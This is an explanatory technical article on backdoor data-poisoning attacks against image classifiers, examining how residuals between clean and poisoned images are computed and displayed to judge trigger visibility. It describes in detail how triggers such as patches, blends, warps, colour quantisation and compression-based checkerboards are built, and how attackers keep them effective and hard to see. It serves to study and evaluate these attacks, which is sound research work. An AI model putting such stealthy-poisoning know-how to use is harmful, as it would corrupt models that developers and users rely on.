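# Residual analysis of poisoned images: judging how visible a backdoor trigger is

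## What is a backdoor trigger, and why compare clean and poisoned images?

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered images to the training data so that the trained classifier behaves normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Researchers who study these attacks want to know how easily a person could see the trigger. They commonly show this by subtracting one version of an image from the other, with and without the trigger, and displaying the difference, called the residual.

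Nearly all of this work happens in laboratories. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over how a model is trained. The real cases it documents involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no image classifier. It also warns that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

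### Planting a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a neural network that finds the signs in a road scene and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign photographs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the clean and altered photographs together.

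The yellow square is the trigger. The photograph without the square is a clean image, and the same photograph with it is a poisoned image. More generally, a trigger can be any change that turns a clean image *x* into an altered image T(*x*). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists stickers, faint overlays, geometric warps and everyday objects such as eyeglasses.

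A network learns the backdoor because training adjusts its weights to reduce the total error across all training images, including the poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) explains that poisoned images count the same as clean ones in this total, so an attacker who controls only some of the data doesn't need to change the training procedure. A red octagon with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" produces a large error at first. Weights that link the yellow square to "speed limit" remove this error and add almost none on clean images, which have no yellow square. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this link in their traffic-sign networks, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

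The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned images, so a customer who checked only the average would have seen little wrong. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

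The poisoning rate of a backdoor attack is the share of training images that carry the trigger. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks, mostly at rates of 5% and 0.3%. In a set the size of the traffic-sign collection, those rates would mean about 430 and 26 poisoned photographs. Some papers count the rate within a single class, which makes the same attack look larger. In a set with ten equal classes, for example, poisoning 6% of one class means poisoning 0.6% of the whole set.

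The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The usual definition excludes images already in that class. For example, if the chosen class is speed-limit signs, classifying a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign is correct and isn't evidence that the trigger worked. With a BadNets-style patch at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues measured success rates from 86.7% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

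Any claim about a trigger's visibility should include the attack's success rate, because a trigger of zero strength is invisible but has no effect. The important question is how faint a trigger can be while the model still learns it.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned photographs show stop signs but have false labels. Checking the labels against the photographs can reveal the attack, however faint the trigger is.

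A clean-label attack leaves the correct labels in place. In the traffic-sign case, the attacker would put yellow squares on photographs of speed-limit signs, keep the label "speed limit", and hope that the network learns to associate the square with that class. This simple version worked badly when Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tried it in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's training images, the attack exceeded a 50% success rate for only one of the ten classes. They suggest that the network can already recognise a correctly labelled image from its ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

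Their remedy was to make the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger, either by morphing them slightly towards another class or by adding a small perturbation computed to confuse a classifier. The residual between such an image and the original photograph therefore contains both this change and the trigger.

NIST notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned images but make a more realistic assumption, that the attacker can supply images without controlling the labeling. Keeping the label correct and hiding the trigger are separate ways to get a poisoned image past a human inspector. In *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues judged that nobody had yet combined the two perfectly.

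### Who looks at a poisoned image

"Would a person notice?" depends on which person, and on what that person has to look at.

A curator checks training data before a model learns from it. The attacker may have posted altered pictures online and waited for somebody to collect them. From this situation, Guo and colleagues derive a formal requirement called "poisoned data indistinguishability", which says that the poisoned images should be as hard as possible to tell from the clean ones in the set. The curator sees thousands of images with their labels and normally has no earlier versions to compare them with. Gu and colleagues, however, added poisoned copies and left the originals in the set, so a search for near-duplicates might in principle have found matching pairs.

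But their main scenario had no curator. The customer outsources training to the attacker and receives only the finished network. Nobody on the customer's side sees the poisoned photographs, which is one reason the trigger could be as visible as a bright yellow square.

An operator watches what goes into the model once it is running. For a traffic-sign classifier, that is the camera feed, if anyone watches it. The operator has no clean original either, because the sign on the road has a sticker on it and no camera recorded the same scene without the sticker. The attacker may also use a stronger trigger at run time than in the training data. Tsipras and colleagues point out that some attack scenarios don't limit how visible the run-time trigger can be.

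Unlike the curator and the operator, a researcher comparing attacks has both *x* and the T(*x*) made from it, and can view them side by side, compute distances between them, or subtract one from the other to get a residual. The researcher still has to choose which poisoned image to measure, because the training image and the run-time image may carry triggers of different strengths. Tajalli and colleagues found that for several attacks the training-time change was smaller, so how visible a trigger seems depends on which image was measured. The residual of the training image is relevant to what the curator might see, while judging what the operator might see requires the residual of the run-time image.

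### How visibility became a design goal

The yellow square and the bomb and flower stickers that Gu and colleagues used were all plainly visible. A few months later, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an insider who adds a handful of images to the training set of a face-recognition system. Because a curator might inspect the training set, they made it an explicit goal that the trigger be hard to detect "even when human beings examine the poisoning instances".

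Their method was blending. Given a clean image *x* and a pattern *k*, the poisoned image is

α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*

where α, the blend ratio, runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.2 each pixel is one-fifth pattern and four-fifths original. They blended in a Hello Kitty cartoon, random noise and pictures of glasses, and chose a low α for training and a high one for the attack itself. With purple sunglasses at α = 0.2, 57 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000 gave a success rate above 90% when the sunglasses later appeared at full strength. For the claim that the faint sunglasses were hard to see, the paper offers example pictures and the researchers' own impression of them.

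In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) reprinted examples from three earlier papers and argued that anyone could spot the anomaly, which undermined the attacks' stealth. For their own triggers, they used small changes in pixel intensity instead of recognisable pictures. In their illustration, a network reads a seemingly normal "No Entry" sign as "Ahead Only". Poisoning around 1% of the data gave a success rate above 90%. By their definition, a stealthy change is hard for people to see and, ideally, hard for a machine detector to find.

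In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues tested fainter versions of the standard CIFAR-10 trigger, a black-and-white pattern, three pixels by three, that overwrote one corner of the image. They added a fixed amount to the pixels under the white squares and subtracted it from those under the black ones. They tried amounts of 16, 32 and 64, on a scale where 255 reproduces the full pattern. The weaker triggers failed with 75 poisoned images in the target class but worked with 300. When a model trained on the faintest trigger responded to it more than 20% of the time, an attacker could raise the success rate to nearly 100% by showing the model the full-strength pattern after training.

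*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) defined invisibility by two computed similarity scores. One was LPIPS, a distance between two images calculated from a neural network's features. One version of the attack hid the trigger in the least significant bit of each pixel value, which changed each value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Guo and colleagues report that this version had a 96.6% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 4%.

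By 2021, researchers routinely classified backdoor attacks as visible or invisible. Nguyen and Tran's WaNet attack warped the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, on the theory that people are poor at noticing smooth distortions. Guo and colleagues illustrated WaNet in their overview with the original image, the poisoned image, and the difference between them, magnified by a factor of two. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues trained a network to hide a short text string in each image as faint noise that differed from image to image.

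That last paper also credits Chen and colleagues with first treating stealth as a matter of visibility, but it words their criterion differently. It says poisoned images should be indistinguishable from their benign counterparts so that they evade human inspection. Chen and colleagues wrote about people examining the poisoned images and did not mention benign counterparts. The difference is small, but the later wording fits the researcher's setting better than the curator's.

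Invisibility to people remains a design goal, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tests for it with human participants. The idea of stealth has also widened. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a progression from visible triggers to imperceptible ones, and then to attacks that also try to hide in the model's internal features. Tajalli and colleagues complain that the field still uses "stealthiness" for several distinct claims, only one of which is that the trigger is hard to see.

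### From a faint residual to a stealthy attack

A residual enters this literature as evidence, and the argument it supports has two steps, which papers often leave implicit.

In the perception step, a researcher sees that the residual (the difference image) looks faint and infers that people will not notice the trigger. In the traffic-sign case, the researcher subtracts the clean stop sign from the poisoned one, sees an almost black rectangle, and concludes that a curator scrolling through the training photographs would overlook the poisoned one.

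In the stealth step, the researcher infers that the attack as a whole is stealthy because people will not notice the trigger. The researcher concludes that the poisoned photographs will stay in the training set and that the backdoor will survive until someone uses it.

The perception step is a claim about human vision, which experiments with people can test. The stealth step also covers other ways the attack might be exposed, including through the labels, software that screens the data, and examination of the trained model. Either step could be true while the other is false.

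## How is a residual computed and displayed?

The perception step begins when a researcher looks at a residual and finds it faint. How faint it looks depends partly on the trigger and partly on how the researcher chose to display the subtraction as an image. Some papers report these display choices in a caption, and others omit them.

### From two images to one picture

For a clean image *x* and a trigger function T, the residual is

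*r* = T(*x*) − *x*

*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses this definition for an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. The residual has one value for each pixel in each colour channel, so a 32×32 colour image has a residual of 3,072 values. In a standard 8-bit image, each pixel value is a whole number of grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), so residual values can range from −255 to 255.

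The residual shows the change that reached the image, which may differ from the pattern the attacker tried to add. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds a random pattern that raises some pixel values and lowers others by the same fixed amount, which was 10 grey levels for handwritten digits. These digits have black backgrounds, and a black pixel can't get darker, so about half of the pattern disappears in the background.

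Turning a residual into a picture takes six steps:

1. Align the two images. They need the same size, crop, orientation and channel order, because a shift of a single pixel would create false differences along every edge. They also need the same scale of values. Training software often subtracts a dataset's mean from each image and divides by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 64 grey levels, a difference of 8 becomes 0.125 until someone converts it back.
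2. Subtract in a signed number type. Image software usually loads pixels as unsigned 8-bit numbers, which can't be negative and wrap round instead. In that type, 120 − 128 gives 248, so a slight darkening looks almost white.
3. Decide what to do with the sign. Taking absolute values shows lighter and darker changes alike, on a black background. The alternative is to centre the picture on mid-grey, so that unchanged pixels have the value 128, lightened pixels are brighter and darkened pixels are dimmer.
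4. Multiply the differences by the gain. In a centred picture, this comes before adding 128.
5. Clip the result to the range 0–255, because the screen can't show anything outside it.
6. Keep the three colour channels as a colour picture, or combine them into a single grey one.

Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, give a formula for the version with absolute values. With *x*ₚ for the poisoned image and γ for the gain, the displayed difference is

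D = γ|*x* − *x*ₚ|

The formula leaves out clipping, which the display imposes anyway.

### The same change at different gains

Suppose a trigger raises a pixel from 120 to 128, a difference of 8. This difference is displayed as 16 at a gain of 2 and as 40 at a gain of 5. At a gain of 50, the product is 400, which clips to 255, so the pixel looks pure white. If the picture is centred on mid-grey (128), a gain of 5 gives the same pixel a value of 168 and gives a pixel that darkened by 8 a value of 88.

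| Change in grey levels | Gain 2 | Gain 5 | Gain 20 | Gain 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 80 | 200 |
| 8 | 16 | 40 | 160 | 255 (clipped) |
| 60 | 120 | 255 (clipped) | 255 (clipped) | 255 (clipped) |

Low values look even darker than a reader would expect from the numbers. On a standard computer display, a pixel with a value of 16 gives off about 0.5% as much light as a white one, and a pixel with a value of 40 about 2%. A change of 8 grey levels therefore looks nearly black at a gain of 2. At a gain as high as 50, by contrast, every change above 5 grey levels becomes white, so changes of 6 and 60 look the same.

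Published gains cover this whole range. Nguyen and Tran (2021) magnify residuals by 2 in *WaNet*, their paper on an image-warping attack. The BppAttack paper uses 5. Hammoud and Ghanem use 20 in their opening figure and 50 in their supplement. The WaNet and BppAttack papers both include a residual of WaNet, but at different gains. Before clipping, an identical change would have values 2.5 times as high in the BppAttack paper as in the WaNet paper.

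The differences matter most for weak triggers. By default, BppAttack keeps 5 bits per colour channel instead of 8. This leaves 32 permitted values, about 8.2 grey levels apart, so rounding a pixel to the nearest one changes it by at most about 4.1. (The attack also dithers, spreading the rounding errors to neighbouring pixels, which can change some pixels by more.) A change of 4.1 displays as 8 at WaNet's gain, about 21 at BppAttack's own, and about 206 at a gain of 50, so the same residual could look like an almost black rectangle or a bright field of speckles.

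Other papers do not state the gain. In the dispersed-pixel paper, Wang and colleagues write that the difference between clean and poisoned images is "unnoticeable in the residual maps". Their trigger changes pixel values by 10 grey levels on the handwritten digits and by 4 on CIFAR-10. If they displayed these differences without magnifying them, the maps would look black on most screens, whether or not a person could see the trigger in the image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition*, Chen and Xu (2024) print a row of residuals from several attacks, also without stating the gain in the caption.

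Readers therefore can't compare residual pictures from different papers by eye. Comparing panels within one figure is safer, as long as they all use the same clean image and gain and few pixels have clipped. The WaNet figure nearly meets these conditions, since it shows several attacks on one original image, all magnified by 2.

### Other choices that change the picture

Some software scales each residual to its own maximum instead of using a fixed gain. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) gives a formula that averages the absolute differences over the three colour channels, subtracts the smallest average in the image, and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1. The paper uses these values to control where a compression program preserves detail, which requires only the relative size of the changes.

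This scaling hides how strong the trigger is. A residual whose largest change is 2 grey levels gets an effective gain of about 128, while one whose largest change is 200 gets a gain of about 1.3, so both are pure white at their brightest point. A single strongly changed pixel can also make the rest of a residual look empty, because a change of 4 displays as grey level 5 when the largest change is 200.

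Subtracting the minimum can mislead too. If every pixel has changed by either 4 or 5 grey levels, the pixels that changed by 4 turn black and look untouched.

In a heat map, the software assigns a colour to each value, for example from blue for no change to red for the largest change. A reader who doesn't know what value red stands for can tell only where the changes are, and even a tiny difference can look alarming in red. A colour scale labelled in grey levels avoids this problem, as long as every panel uses the same scale.

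Discarding the sign of a residual can remove its pattern. The dispersed-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 consists of random blocks, some 4 grey levels lighter and some 4 darker. Taking absolute values gives every block the value 4, so the residual becomes a flat square except where the poisoned image reached pure black or white. At a gain of 20, a picture centred on mid-grey would show the blocks clearly as values of 208 and 48, while the absolute version would show them all as 80.

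Combining the colour channels can also hide a trigger. One version of the attack by Chen and Xu changes the two channels that carry colour information but not the brightness channel. Suppose a trigger raises a pixel's red value by 10 and lowers its green value by 5. The standard brightness formula weights red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so the brightness changes by 0.299 × 10 − 0.587 × 5, or about 0.06 grey levels. A researcher who converts both images to grey before subtracting will see nothing at this pixel. Averaging the absolute differences over the three channels instead gives 5, and taking the largest gives 10.

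Researchers have to enlarge small images to print them. Copying each pixel of a 32×32 residual into a block of identical pixels preserves the values but gives the picture hard square edges. Smooth enlargement blends neighbouring values, which blurs isolated changes and lowers their peaks.

The order of subtracting and resizing also matters. For example, a fine checkerboard trigger might raise and lower alternate pixels by 4 grey levels. If a researcher first shrinks both images by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels, the changes cancel and the residual is zero everywhere. If the researcher instead subtracts first, takes absolute values and then shrinks the result in the same way, every pixel has the value 4.

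Some papers mix resolutions. Nguyen and Tran calculated similarity scores for WaNet at 224×224, although they trained on images between 28 and 64 pixels wide. In the dispersed-pixel paper, Wang and colleagues resized traffic-sign images for display. Resolution also affects how much of the image a trigger covers. A 4×4-pixel patch fills about 1.6% of a 32×32 image but only 0.03% of a 224×224 one. Tajalli and colleagues observed this effect with the DFBA attack, whose fixed-size trigger makes a relatively smaller change to larger images. They recommend that any claim about a trigger's size include the resolution.

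Finally, the choice of images affects how visible a trigger appears, because the residuals of many attacks depend on the underlying picture. BppAttack's colour reduction, for instance, leaves pure black and pure white pixels unchanged, and warping a patch of uniform sky changes nothing. An author could make either attack's residual look fainter by picking suitable photographs. For CIFAR-10, the dispersed-pixel paper shows one randomly chosen image from each of the ten classes. Random choice guards against flattering examples, though a single image per class is little evidence about the worst cases. The WaNet paper also prints poisoned images that people in its inspection test found easiest to distinguish, which are more informative about how the attack might fail.

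### Saving an image rounds the residual

Many triggers initially produce fractional pixel values. WaNet's warp takes each new pixel from a position between existing pixels and blends their values. A point a quarter of the way from a pixel of 120 to a neighbour of 121 has the value 120.25. BppAttack's formula changes a pixel of 120 to 123.39. An array in memory can hold these fractions, but an ordinary image file stores only whole numbers.

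Researchers met this problem earlier with adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to make a classifier without a backdoor give a wrong answer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats pixel values as continuous while computing the changes, then rounds the values to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The changes are so small that the effects of rounding "cannot be ignored", so the paper reports success rates measured after rounding.

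In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list what common file formats can store. JPEG and BMP normally use 8-bit whole numbers for each colour channel, and PNG uses 8 or 16 bits. TIFF and OpenEXR can store fractions, but AI researchers seldom use them for training images. To remove a fraction, some programs round to the nearest whole number, some drop the fraction, and some round up.

With ordinary rounding, any change of less than half a grey level is lost. A pixel that goes from 120 to 120.4 is saved as 120, and its residual is zero. Dropping the fraction can erase a larger increase, since 120.9 also becomes 120. But it turns a decrease of 0.1 into a full grey level, because 119.9 becomes 119. Rounding up does the reverse. Two programs that round differently can therefore save the same array and produce files with different residuals.

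*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) uses one symbol for the real-valued change after the attack and another for the whole-number change after the image is converted into a valid file. In the paper's most basic case, an algorithm chooses whether to round the change to each pixel value up or down, instead of always rounding to the nearest whole number. An attacker could use this choice to keep a change effective, so rounding the residual in memory doesn't reliably predict the file's residual.

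The version in memory can still be useful when the attacker controls the training process, as the WaNet and BppAttack papers both assume. Such an attacker could feed fractional values straight to the network without saving them, and the network would then learn from the array in memory. But a curator sees the decoded file, and a model trained on a downloaded dataset learns from that file too.

### Lossy compression changes the trigger too

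Saving as PNG rounds the values once and then preserves them exactly. JPEG discards more information. It divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number called the quantisation step and rounds the result. A program that opens the file multiplies the rounded result by the same step, but it can't recover what the rounding removed.

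*Feature Distillation* (2018), which tries to use this rounding as a defence against adversarial images, explains that rounding can either remove or enlarge a small change. Suppose the step is 10 and a trigger raises the strength of one pattern by 2. If the strength was 42, the clean and poisoned versions (42 and 44) both decode to 40, so the trigger disappears. If it was 44, the clean version decodes to 40 and the poisoned version (46) decodes to 50, so the change grows from 2 to 10.

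Such distortion can disable a backdoor. Hammoud and Ghanem report that their frequency-based trigger almost completely stopped working after 20% JPEG compression of the inputs. An attacker who also controlled training could compensate by including compressed poisoned images in the training data. The success rate then stayed above 80% even beyond 25% compression.

Li and colleagues studied an attacker who can only supply a dataset that somebody later downloads and decompresses. They used traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces, resized every image to 64×64, compressed both clean and poisoned images, and trained classifiers on the decoded images. Their main comparison used a neural-network compression program called Mbt-2018 and tested three attacks with faint triggers: WaNet, BppAttack and FTrojan, which alters particular spatial frequencies.

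The table gives the attack success rates for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. For the columns marked "adjusted", the researchers set the compression program to use more data for the regions of each poisoned image with the most fine detail.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adjusted | Traffic signs, standard | Traffic signs, adjusted | Faces, standard | Faces, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
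| FTrojan | 12.5% | 94.9% | 30.6% | 89.3% | 31.2% | 92.3% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 96.2% | 42.3% | 87.2% | 32.7% | 96.0% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 98.4% | 72.3% | 93.9% | 79.0% | 98.9% |

The original papers reported success rates on CIFAR-10 of 99.55% for WaNet and 99.91% for BppAttack without this compression. WaNet withstood compression best here, but its advantage depended on the classifier, and its success rate on compressed CIFAR-10 images was only 16.7% with a smaller network, MobileNetV2. Two clean-label attacks also had low success rates on traffic signs, at 10.0% and 17.3%.

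The result doesn't depend on one compression program. On CIFAR-10, JPEG 2000 gave success rates close to those in the table: 12.4% for FTrojan, 48.3% for BppAttack and 75.1% for WaNet. But the compression was fairly heavy. The standard traffic-sign files averaged 1.6 bits per pixel with one neural-network program and 1.9 with JPEG, compared with 24 for an uncompressed colour image. Li and colleagues found that stronger compression did more damage, so a dataset saved at high quality might preserve more of the trigger.

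These numbers show why the residual and the attack's success rate need to be measured on the same version of the images. If the dataset is distributed as compressed files, the images a curator opens no longer have the faint residual computed from the images in memory, and the attack may no longer have its high success rate.

The adjusted compression can also make the two residuals differ. When Li and colleagues removed the original trigger from the test images but kept the adjusted compression, the backdoor still worked 41% to 48% of the time. Without either, it worked less than 1% of the time. As they argue, the original trigger was responsible for much of the effect, but this uneven compression had itself become a partial trigger, which a residual computed before compression could not reveal.

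Their own attack relies on this kind of distortion alone. The attacker compresses the images to be poisoned with a checkerboard setting that preserves more detail in some squares than in others, and compresses the clean images evenly. In the main comparison, this attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. The attacker adds nothing to the pixels before compression, so a residual computed from the arrays in memory would be zero everywhere. Compression creates the trigger, so only the decoded file contains it.

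Resaving the file can change the trigger again. Li and colleagues recompressed traffic-sign images as JPEGs at quality 75, the default. The checkerboard attack still succeeded 95.7% of the time with a coarse two-by-two pattern and 88.9% with a finer eight-by-eight one. FTrojan's success rate fell to 17.9%, even after the adjusted compression. At quality 50, the checkerboard attack's success rate fell to 79.6% with the coarse pattern and 73.3% with the finer one.

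A researcher should therefore save both images, reopen the files, and subtract the decoded pixels. The files should be the versions that the curator or the model would receive, after any resizing and recompression. The clean image must also be saved in the same format at the normal quality setting, because subtracting an uncompressed original from a compressed poisoned image adds ordinary compression loss to the residual. Li and colleagues illustrate their checkerboard attack with uncompressed originals, compressed poisoned images and a row of residuals. If the residuals come from those pairs, they include some compression loss that would be there without any trigger.

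## What does a residual reveal about how a trigger was made?

A residual often identifies the type of trigger, because each way of altering an image leaves its own pattern of differences. A researcher can derive the pattern from the definition *r* = T(*x*) − *x* by writing out the rule T that makes the poisoned image and subtracting the clean image *x*. Sometimes *x* cancels out, which means the trigger changes every image in the same way. More often part of *x* remains, and the residual contains traces of the clean image as well as the trigger.

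The main types of trigger are several years old but still in use. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) builds its backdoored models with three of them: a white patch, a blended patch and WaNet's warp.

### Patches, blends and stripes

Patches and blends share one formula. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) describes a poisoned image by a trigger pattern, a transparency, and a mask marking the pixels that the trigger leaves alone. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also uses a single function for both types. Let *t* be the pattern (the *k* of the blending formula given earlier), let α be its opacity, and let *m* be 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The residual is then

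*r* = α·*m*·(*t* − *x*)

An opaque patch has α = 1, so its residual is *t* − *x* inside the patch and zero outside. A white patch (255) raises a dark pixel of 60 by 195 grey levels, but a bright cloud pixel of 245 by only 10. On most photographs the residual is a compact bright block with sharp edges. The block contains a negative of whatever the patch covered, but readers will seldom see it because even a gain of 2 turns every difference above 127 into pure white.

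A blend usually covers the whole image at low opacity, so *m* = 1 everywhere and

*r* = α(*t* − *x*) = α*t* − α*x*

The first term is a faint copy of the pattern, and the second is a faint negative of the clean image. If α = 0.1 and the pattern pixel is 200, a clean pixel of 50 becomes 65, a change of +15. A clean pixel of 200 doesn't change, and one of 250 becomes 245, a change of −5. In a residual centred on mid-grey at a gain of 5, the three pixels are 203, 128 and 103, so the darkest part of the photograph is the brightest part of the residual. If the researcher takes absolute values instead, they are 75, 0 and 25. The residual then no longer looks like a negative, because pixels much darker or much brighter than the pattern both look light.

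The attacker used one pattern throughout, but a reader who doesn't expect this ghost of the photograph might mistakenly blame it on badly aligned images or conclude that the attacker designed a separate trigger for each picture.

Published measurements fit the formula. In their paper on sample-specific triggers, Li and colleagues also tested a white square with a cross-line, once as an opaque patch and once blended in at 10%. On ImageNet photographs, the largest pixel change was 235.6 grey levels for the patch and 23.4 for the blend, almost exactly a tenth. They note that the blended square is still quite obvious, especially on a dark background, where *t* − *x* is largest for a white pattern.

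With two pairs of images, a researcher can recover the attacker's settings. Suppose the clean pixels at one position are 50 and 250, and the residuals are +15 and −5. The residual fell by 20 while the clean value rose by 200, so α = 20/200 = 0.1, and *t* = 50 + 15/0.1 = 200. Saving the files as 8-bit images adds an error of up to half a grey level to each residual. If α is already known, this error shifts the estimate of *t* by up to 5, so it helps to fit a line through many pairs.

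An attack's name doesn't reliably indicate what its residual looks like. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes a blend as a pattern over the entire image. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, the attack called "Blended" is a small patch mixed in at a weight of 0.2, which leaves only a faint square. The residual also depends on the pattern. Under the same formula, Hello Kitty leaves a recognisable cartoon, while a random pattern leaves something that looks like static. Chen and colleagues found the random pattern harder to notice at the same blend ratio.

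Sinusoidal triggers produce stripes. The attacker adds a wave to the image, for example

*r* = *A* sin(2π*fj*/*w*)

where *j* is the pixel's column, *w* is the width of the image, *f* is the number of cycles and *A* is the strength. The clean image drops out, so apart from clipping and rounding the stripes are the same in every poisoned picture. With six cycles, a residual centred on mid-grey has six light bands and six dark ones. Taking absolute values turns the dark bands light, and the reader counts twelve. On a black background, clipping removes the dark half of the wave and the count goes back to six.

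### Warps

WaNet only moves existing pixels, so its residual comes from the photograph itself.

Nguyen and Tran start with a four-by-four grid of control points. They give each point a random horizontal and vertical shift, scaled so that the average size of the shifts is 0.5. They then use smooth interpolation to extend the shifts to every pixel, and keep any shift from reaching outside the image. The resulting warping field *M* specifies how far away to look for each pixel's new value. The grid's 32 random numbers determine the whole field, and the attacker uses the same field for every image.

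The poisoned pixel at position *p* is therefore *x*(*p* + *M*(*p*)). For a small shift, the change is roughly the slope of the brightness multiplied by the distance moved:

*r* ≈ ∇*x* · *M*

Here ∇*x* is the gradient, the number of grey levels by which the image changes per pixel in each direction. Suppose brightness jumps from 120 to 180 between two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a traffic sign. Shifting the image half a pixel across this edge gives a value of 150, a change of 30 grey levels. In a patch of sky where brightness changes by only 0.8 grey levels per pixel, the same shift changes a pixel by 0.4, which rounding erases when the image is saved.

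The residual of a warp therefore looks like a line drawing of the photograph. The lines vary in strength because the warping field varies from place to place, and because only movement across an edge contributes to the residual. Where the shift runs along an edge, it is at right angles to the gradient, so their dot product is zero and the line disappears.

A residual can also follow edges when the attack doesn't move any part of the image. *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran an edge detector over each photograph, filled the outlines with a single greenish colour that encoded the attacker's information, and trained a neural network to hide the coloured outlines in the picture. The magnified difference images follow the edges.

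The equation can help distinguish a warp from colour hidden in the outlines. The field has two unknowns at each pixel, the horizontal and vertical shifts, while a colour image gives three equations per pixel, one for each channel. If the trigger is a fixed warp, one smooth field should explain the residuals of every image, but there is no reason to expect such a field if the trigger is colour hidden in the outlines.

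### Colour quantisation

BppAttack rounds colours to a smaller set of values. Wang and colleagues give the rule for reducing an image from *m* bits per channel to *d* bits:

T(*x*) = round(*x*·(2ᵈ − 1)/(2ᵐ − 1)) · (2ᵐ − 1)/(2ᵈ − 1)

Reducing 8 bits to 5 gives a spacing of 255/31 ≈ 8.23 grey levels and a limit of half that, about 4.1.

Within this limit, the residual depends on the original value. Whole-number values from 112 to 119 all become 115.16, so the residual falls from +3.2 to −3.8 as the original brightens. At 120 the rounded value jumps to 123.39, and the residual jumps to +3.4. Across a smoothly brightening sky, this produces repeated bands in the residual, which appear in the poisoned image as flat steps of colour.

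Dithering breaks up the bands. Floyd–Steinberg dithering, the method used here, works through the image pixel by pixel and passes each rounding error on to neighbours it hasn't yet reached. In a flat area where every pixel is 120, rounding without dithering changes them all to 123.39, so the residual is a uniform +3.4. With dithering, about 59% become 123.39 and 41% become 115.16, which keeps the average near 120 and makes the residual a speckle of +3.4 and −4.8.

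The −4.8 exceeds the limit of 4.1 because a pixel can carry error from its neighbours as well as its own. The combined error can reach one full step, about 8.2 grey levels. Dithering therefore makes the largest changes bigger while hiding the bands that might reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by showing the residual for traffic signs with and without dithering.

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was high with 6 bits or fewer but dropped at 7. By the same calculation, the limit without dithering is about 2 grey levels at 6 bits and 1 at 7.

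### Hidden messages, frequencies and colour filters

Steganographic triggers hide information in the image. Overwriting the least significant bits changes pixel values by at most 1, so the residual looks black at any ordinary gain. When a neural network hides the information, the noise can follow the content of the image. In *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) hid a grey version of a photograph from the target class inside each poisoned image. The residual depends on both pictures, so it varies from one poisoned image to the next even when the hidden photograph stays the same.

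A residual can differ from image to image and still be easy to see. In the input-aware attack, a network generates a new trigger for each image. Hou and colleagues show a residual from this attack and describe the trigger as clearly visible. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), these triggers typically cause small, localised changes, and the attacker designs them so that one image's trigger doesn't work on another.

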